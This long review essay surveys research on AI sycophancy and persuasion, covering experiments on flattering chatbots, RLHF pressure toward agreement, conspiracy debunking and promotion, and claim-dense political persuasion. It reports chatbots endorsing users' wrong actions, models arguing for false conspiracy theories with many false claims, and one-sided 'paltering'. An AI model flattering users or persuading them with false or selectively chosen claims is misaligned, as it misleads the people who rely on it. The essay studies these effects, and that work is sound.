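The best-known experiments on real users concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 AI models and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

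The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

People who received a sycophantic reply were more convinced that they had been right than people who received a critical one, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted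 fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and, in the live conversations, were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. Some described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why fewer people wanted to make amends.

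These experiments compare endorsement with criticism, so they can't show how far endorsement alone moved people. In the live conversations, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (instructions from the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues). Some of the difference may therefore come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but the real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

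### When agreeable advice moderates people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the entrenchment view. Unlike Cheng and her co-authors, Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that made its decisions without AI. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

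The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree and to flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together after using it than people who decided alone. If sycophancy entrenched people, they should have ended up further apart. The moderating effect was smaller with the more sycophantic chatbot, but even that one did not push people significantly further apart than deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

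A plausible explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't thought of. If 62% of the considerations supported a person's leaning, 38% did not, and some of those may have been new to that person. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD and raised confidence by 0.14 SD, so higher confidence after a chat is not alone a sign of distortion. In the number game, by contrast, a chatbot that offered only sequences fitting a person's guess gave them no reason to reconsider it.

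People may hold their views on an unfamiliar economic choice more loosely than their views on politics or a quarrel with a friend. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied four political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Batista and Griffiths, the study found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the same experiments found no effect from standard models. For political attitudes and economic choices, the evidence for entrenchment therefore comes mainly from chatbots that researchers had made more agreeable than usual. Personal conflicts may be different, since Cheng and her co-authors checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

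### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If raters favour the answer that agrees with them in 55 out of 100 choices between equally good answers, the second model will score agreeable answers slightly higher. A chatbot trained hard enough to maximise that score could end up agreeing almost every time, even if nobody wanted it to flatter users.

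A reply can also seem more helpful when it assumes the user is right, as *Helpful, harmless, honest* points out. Training a model to be friendly may make it more likely to agree with users, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers asked models the same questions with and without a wrong belief from the user, to separate agreement from ordinary mistakes.

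Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users give lower ratings to a less agreeable chatbot. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, this version's final accuracy was 82%, compared with 60% for the unmodified model. Yet participants gave it an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model, and also rated it as less respectful and less trustworthy. The instructions may have changed its tone as well as how often it disagreed, so participants may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement.

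Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. But their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and only 4% with the unmodified one, which fits the idea that ordinary chatbots rarely give people reason to doubt their views.

Approval does not seem to keep rising with flattery. Naveed and Fain found that the two versions they had made more sycophantic were rated no higher than the unmodified model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Developers also have a reason to limit flattery, since it can become obvious enough to annoy people, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew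 in April 2025. Training on approval can therefore explain why chatbots are agreeable without implying that they will keep becoming more agreeable.

### Friends, yes-men and search engines

Sceptics reply that none of this is new. People have always taken their grievances to friends who would side with them, and Chandra and his co-authors themselves mention King Lear and the yes-men who surround powerful people. Search engines can also reinforce a guess. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people tend to search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give a fairer picture, and don't realise that their wording has skewed the results.

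One argument is that agreement is now much easier to get, because anyone can consult an agreeable chatbot at any hour, for as long as they like. This might also make people less inclined to turn to friends who would disagree. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks, and concludes that sycophantic AI changes how users approach their closest relationships.

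Another answer is that a chatbot seems independent. Ruth knows her best friend is on her side and can discount what the friend says, but she may think a chatbot has no side. The evidence for this is mixed. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But the researchers also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The label made no difference to how much the reply influenced them, which suggests that a flattering reply from a human stranger would do as much harm.

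Chatbots differ more clearly from friends in how they learn to respond. Friends want approval, but they also have other reasons for what they say. They may know the other person in the quarrel, or have to live with the consequences of bad advice. A chatbot trained on ratings has no such ties, and the person who rates the reply may be the one who wanted to hear it. A chatbot can also write a new argument for whatever the user has just said, while a search engine can only rank existing pages.

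We still don't know how much more agreeable chatbots are than friends. Cheng and her co-authors took their human advice from professional columnists and popular answers on Reddit, written by people who had no friendship to protect. Ruth's friends might well have told her that the rubbish in the tree was fine.

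## The case that people are hard to move

Sceptics doubt that an AI system can change Ruth's mind as easily as the previous two cases assume, just by giving her the right words or facts. She has lived beside a wood stove for years, knows what her neighbour can afford, and has thrown away plenty of campaign leaflets. Sceptics expect a chatbot to have about as much success with her as the leaflets did.

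### How people check what they are told

The psychological argument comes from Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS and author of *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him, he argues that people don't credulously accept what they hear, even when most others believe it or a prestigious, charismatic person says it. Mercier calls the ability behind this "open vigilance". *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of the book, explains that people weigh various cues that keep them on guard against harmful beliefs but still let them change their minds when they get the right evidence.

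Ruth might make two such checks on a claim that stoves give off no soot. She would compare it with what she already knows, such as the smell of her street in January. She would also consider whether she has reason to trust the source, and would doubt the claim even more if it came from a stove dealer. A mass campaign tends to do badly on both checks, because it sends similar messages to people who know very different things, and the sender obviously wants something.

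In the abstract of a talk at the University of New England, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier cites as evidence experiments and failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to US presidential campaigns. He accepts that people believe some very strange things, such as that the earth is flat, but he doesn't think credulity is the reason. He argues that rumours and quack medicine succeed because of faults in mental mechanisms that usually work well.

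Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that other writers have greatly exaggerated people's gullibility, but is much less convinced that vigilance makes deception rare and usually unsuccessful. These claims are separate, since someone who catches nine attempts out of ten will still be misled often if there are enough attempts.

### Attention and conviction

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade people but thinks this is easy compared with getting their attention and changing settled views. Experiments get people's attention by paying them to talk to a chatbot. Simon expects such bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future and to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a health service with a chatbot that excels at persuading smokers to quit would still have to find smokers who want to talk to it.

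Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people in experiments are unusually willing to engage. They have volunteered for a long conversation full of information, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. A canvasser at Ruth's door, by contrast, has to get her attention before she shuts it. Tadepalli also thinks people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This point is doubtful, because many people join paid surveys for the money, whatever they think about the topic.

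### The chance that anyone starts the conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, turned the problem of attention into an estimate. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. For a chatbot, this gives

share of people persuaded = chance of entering the conversation × effect of the conversation

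They measured the second factor in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, the chatbot group became 0.36 points more supportive of such policies on a five-point scale, and the teacher group became 0.35 points more supportive. Five weeks later, the differences were 0.21 and 0.20 points.

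The second experiment used a newer model, three political issues and real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better than the human message. The effects were similar among people who had opposed the advocated position beforehand, which counts against the idea that existing convictions protect people from persuasion.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot by buying ads on Meta's platforms, first without offering payment and then with an offer of $1 for taking part. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific and, for comparison, the cost of persuading people with unskippable YouTube ads.

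| Method | Cost per conversation or ad view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad plus $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect, so $3.68 / 0.05 gives about $74. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support the policy on college fees, which is a much smaller change than switching their vote.

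The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers treated the two methods differently. They used the chatbot's full effect from the survey experiment, about 5 percentage points after a month, but cut the ad's effect to 1% of what the experiment measured. Some reduction makes sense, since the experiment told people to watch carefully, and a review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact has minimal effects in general elections. But 1% was the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The median was 14%, which would lower the ad's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect outside the experiment.

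Reach is the larger problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad that offered payment, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Multiplying that share by an effect of 5 percentage points gives about 0.04 percentage points, which is close to the effect the researchers assumed for showing someone a YouTube ad. They estimate that the invitation would win over only about 57,000 people even if 130 million American adults saw it.

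Chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models raised immediate support for the same policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. But making a conversation 50% more effective raises the number of people persuaded by only 50%, while getting 9% of people to start talking, instead of 0.9%, would raise it tenfold.

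### Looking for the effects in the world

Tadepalli accepts that the best models now change more minds in text conversations than champion debaters do. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use such a tool, its effects should be visible by now, but he cannot find them.

Tadepalli begins with the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. If the ads had changed minds, he would expect a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

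Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters, and one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. A Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. One of the firm's partners was impressed by how many people engaged.

Foreign influence operations seem to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda made with ChatGPT described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is fairly direct evidence, since propaganda can't persuade anyone without an audience. But the report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches.

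The polling evidence is much weaker. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and the failure of an AI-made ad is little evidence about conversations. If the 35,000 text conversations had worked as well as the one in the survey experiment, with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they would have won over about 1,750 people across many races, too few for any poll to detect. Even someone who trusts the laboratory results should therefore expect to see no swing, so its absence should hardly change anyone's mind. The low reply rates support Tadepalli's conclusion better, because they show how few people campaigns reached this way.

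Tadepalli also limits his claim to AI that communicates information and opinions directly and excludes AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

### Switching the feed on and off

Social media feeds are a useful precedent because people already choose to look at them, often every day. If an algorithm that selects what people see barely affects their politics, this would support the sceptics' view that people are hard to move even after somebody has their attention.

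The largest early tests suggested that people are hard to move. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though users saw a lot of content from like-minded people.

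Two later experiments on X did find effects. In the first, published in 2025, an independent team used a browser extension to move posts up or down X's ranked feed if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. This changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The second was the seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, who used X's own algorithm without the company's cooperation. At the start, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% were on the chronological one. Random assignment to a feed therefore meant some people switched in each direction.

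| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |

About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample does not explain the lack of effects in the last column.

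Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the switched group's chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still sees many of the accounts it recommended.

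If this is right, the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds could not have detected the algorithm's main effect, because it only switched the algorithm off, and the effect would persist after that. A test in which long-standing chatbot users give up chatbots for a month might find nothing for the same reason.

The results may have other explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average and used X more for hard news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these people may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see. The platforms and their owners' aims also differ.

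The studies also disagree less when compared on the same outcomes. Like the Meta researchers, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation. They did find a change in opinions on current events, where people may have less fixed views. The browser extension did change affective polarisation, probably because it targeted hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm changed the feed in many ways at once.

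The X results still partly support the sceptics. The overall shift after seven weeks was 0.12 SD, which would move a person only from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. This pattern roughly fits Mercier's theory, which predicts that people accept a message more readily when it fits what they already think.

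But the experiment also shows how easily a real effect can be missed, since even with thousands of users it appeared in only one direction of switching. Unintended influence would be even harder to detect in an election, because no campaign is behind it and observers wouldn't know which way to expect votes to swing.

### Tools people open themselves

Getting voters' attention is largely not a problem when they start the conversation. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes campaigns that try to influence what chatbots tell voters who ask about a race. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't seem to recognise the office he was running for. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the race. A chatbot already has the attention of voters who look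 up a transit board just before voting, and many of them probably have no settled view for it to overcome.

It is less clear whether people are as vigilant towards a chatbot as towards a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, and Tomaino thinks participants saw little point in trying to change its mind.

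In 2025, however, Chen and colleagues had a chatbot tell some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person, and found it equally persuasive either way. The topics may explain why the results differ. People may argue about immigration with anyone, but argue about when to exercise only if they think the other side could change its mind.

Vigilance also depends on having something to check claims against, and selective evidence can pass both of Mercier's tests. Each high soot reading in Ruth's feed is true and comes from a monitor she has good reason to trust. She would catch a false claim about her neighbour's heating bill because she knows roughly what he pays, but she doesn't know where the town's soot comes from.

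## The case that AI influence works mainly through facts and reasons

Ruth might also change her mind for a good reason. Suppose she opposes the ban mainly because she worries about her neighbour's heating costs, and a chatbot tells her that the council would pay for his new heater. If she then drops her opposition, the chatbot has influenced her only by telling her something relevant that she would have been unreasonable to ignore. People who think AI influences opinion mainly through facts and reasons hold that most of the opinion change in experiments is of this kind. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have done the most to establish this view, starting with an experiment on people who supposedly ignore evidence.

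### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that people who believe conspiracy theories had rarely heard a good answer to their particular reasons. Psychologists have often explained these beliefs instead by the needs they meet, such as a desire for certainty or control, in which case facts should make little difference. In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovene version of an essay for MIT Technology Review, the three researchers give the example of people who doubt the official account of 11 September because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. Their chatbot's reply is that this is true, but that the fuel burns hot enough to take away more than half of the steel's strength, an answer few believers would get from their relatives.

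In two experiments, US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and instructions to talk each person out of the belief. Their three-round conversation lasted about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

Participants' belief in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers found no sign that the effect had faded after ten days or two months. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*,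 a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

These figures come from the original article, which has since needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September 2026 with samples of 748 and 1,346 people. Its description still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).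 The finding therefore looks sound, although the exact numbers may change a little.

### Which part of the conversation matters

*Just the facts* describes an experiment designed to test whether GPT-4 changes people's beliefs through evidence or by other means, such as being polite, seeming authoritative or wearing them down. Each of the 1,297 participants had one of eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs when it said it wanted to change people's minds, when it kept its answers concise and when it offered information without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

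This is the best evidence for the view because the researchers randomly assigned people to the different versions. People who felt persuaded also overwhelmingly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach. This is weaker evidence, since people may not know why they changed their minds.

Deference to a machine does not seem to explain the effect either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations work even when people think the chatbot is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from an independent group, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI.

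Facts seem to work much better when they answer what a person has said. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some talked with a chatbot and others read a sheet of 15 facts with citations. The chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. When little was known about the event, the chatbot relied less on facts and more on questioning people's evidence and warning them against jumping to conclusions. That approach arguably helps people reason better, whatever they end up believing.

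### The same conversation in reverse

If people change their minds because they receive good evidence, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth than when it argues against it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this with several co-authors in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), and the results are a serious problem for the optimistic version of their view. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

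| Chatbot | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

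The changes are in points on a 100-point scale, and every chatbot except the one in the third row was allowed to lie. On average, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting false theories as at debunking them. In the first two experiments, participants also thought the promoting chatbot made stronger arguments and gave more new information than the debunking one, and was no more biased. In the pooled data from all four experiments, however, participants rated the debunking chatbots more favorably.

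One model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

The truth did have an advantage in some of the results. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, debunking a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting one moved only 7% that far. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion had little effect on posting. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake, so believing it more privately doesn't necessarily mean they will pass it on.

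The third row of the table can also support the facts-and-reasons view. Promotion became much weaker when GPT-4o had to argue accurately, partly because it refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard version's. This would be expected if people respond to the content of the arguments and there is less true evidence for false theories.

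### More facts and less accuracy

Conspiracy theories are unusual because most are false and there is often a lot of evidence against them. The main evidence on political issues, where reasonable people disagree, comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The 707 issues were politically balanced, and the models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

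Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. In the conspiracy study, the effect had not faded after two months, perhaps because there can be a decisive objection to a belief about what happened, while people keep hearing arguments from both sides about taxes.

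The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning that relies on listening and sharing experiences.

Personalisation made little difference. Giving the models information about the person, such as their initial opinion, age or party, or training them on such information, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Every chatbot in the political experiments could respond to what people typed, so the comparison tested only the effect of giving a model more information about someone in advance. That seems to matter much less than answering their last message, so the result is consistent with the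 fact sheet's poor performance against a chatbot that answered each person's own reasons.

Information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, was the best predictor of persuasive success. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and 75% among models trained by their own developers.

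However, telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In an August 2025 experiment, reported in 2026, Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. They tested the instruction, not the number of claims, so the result mainly shows that asking a model for facts is an unreliable way to make it persuasive.

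More troublingly, the 2025 study found that changes which made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

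Changes to the models themselves showed a similar pattern:

| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

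The last two rows are for open models from Meta's Llama family. In the third, the models became more accurate without becoming more persuasive.

When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the models moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The models also made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these averages gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. But people also heard more than three times as many accurate claims, so it isn't clear whether they ended up better or worse informed.

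The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When a model makes more claims, it probably runs out of solid facts and starts adding doubtful ones. A developer could in principle make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, but a developer who cares only about persuasion has no reason to try.

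### Outtalking the experts

The same research group next asked whether skilled people could match a chatbot at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid a variety of people, including competitive debaters, to argue for political positions in text conversations, and compared them with current AI models. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

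| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 14 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI also did better than professional canvassers when real money was involved. Compared with a neutral chat, it persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while the canvassers managed about 7 pence.

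The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers therefore made one version of the AI write at the debaters' length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were.

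This is good evidence that quantity matters, but not that it is the whole explanation. The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The coached debaters also made only about four or five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase. That is fewer than half as many as the restricted AI made, yet they did as well, so either their claims were better chosen or something else about the debaters was persuasive.

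When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please them can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long. But the remaining effect was small, at about 15% of the original.

### Does being moved by facts mean reasoning well?

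Participants could not have checked everything the AI told them in these conversations. It made 37 claims in about 14 minutes, or roughly one every 23 seconds, and participants also had to write replies. If persuasion means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, much of this influence does not qualify, even though it consists of apparent facts.

People do not seem to have instinctively filtered out false claims. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Costello and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion from the conspiracy experiments, and call the process "truth-blind" from the listener's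 side.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people better, but they can't tell from their data which ones apply. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, as the neighbour's heater did for Ruth. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

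The first two are compatible with good reasoning, provided the claims are true and fairly chosen. The third is a sensible rule for dealing with people, because someone arguing for a bad idea will usually run out of things to say. It fails with a chatbot that can produce dozens of claims for either side within seconds, because the length of its list is almost no evidence of which side is right. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same few strong arguments and adding weak or irrelevant ones for some people. If those people were more persuaded, they would be responding to the number of arguments.

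Defenders of this view can reply that everybody relies on claims they can't check, such as what their doctor tells them, and that trusting a source that is usually right is a reasonable way to learn. This is a good reply, but it makes the quality of people's beliefs depend on the source. People who trusted GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 relied on a chatbot whose claims were almost all true. Those who trusted Gemini 3 Pro when it promoted a conspiracy theory may have reasoned the same way, but most of what it told them was false. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded both toward and away from conspiracy beliefs.

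A chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims by choosing them one-sidedly, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Among the conversations in which the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, they looked separately at the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points with the unrestricted GPT-4o, 11.5 with the standard version and 5.1 with the version told to be accurate.

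A related limitation of the political experiments is that each participant heard only the side the researchers had assigned to the chatbot. Moving towards that side is a normal response to hearing a case for it. A better test of reasoning would be whether people favour the side with better evidence after hearing both.

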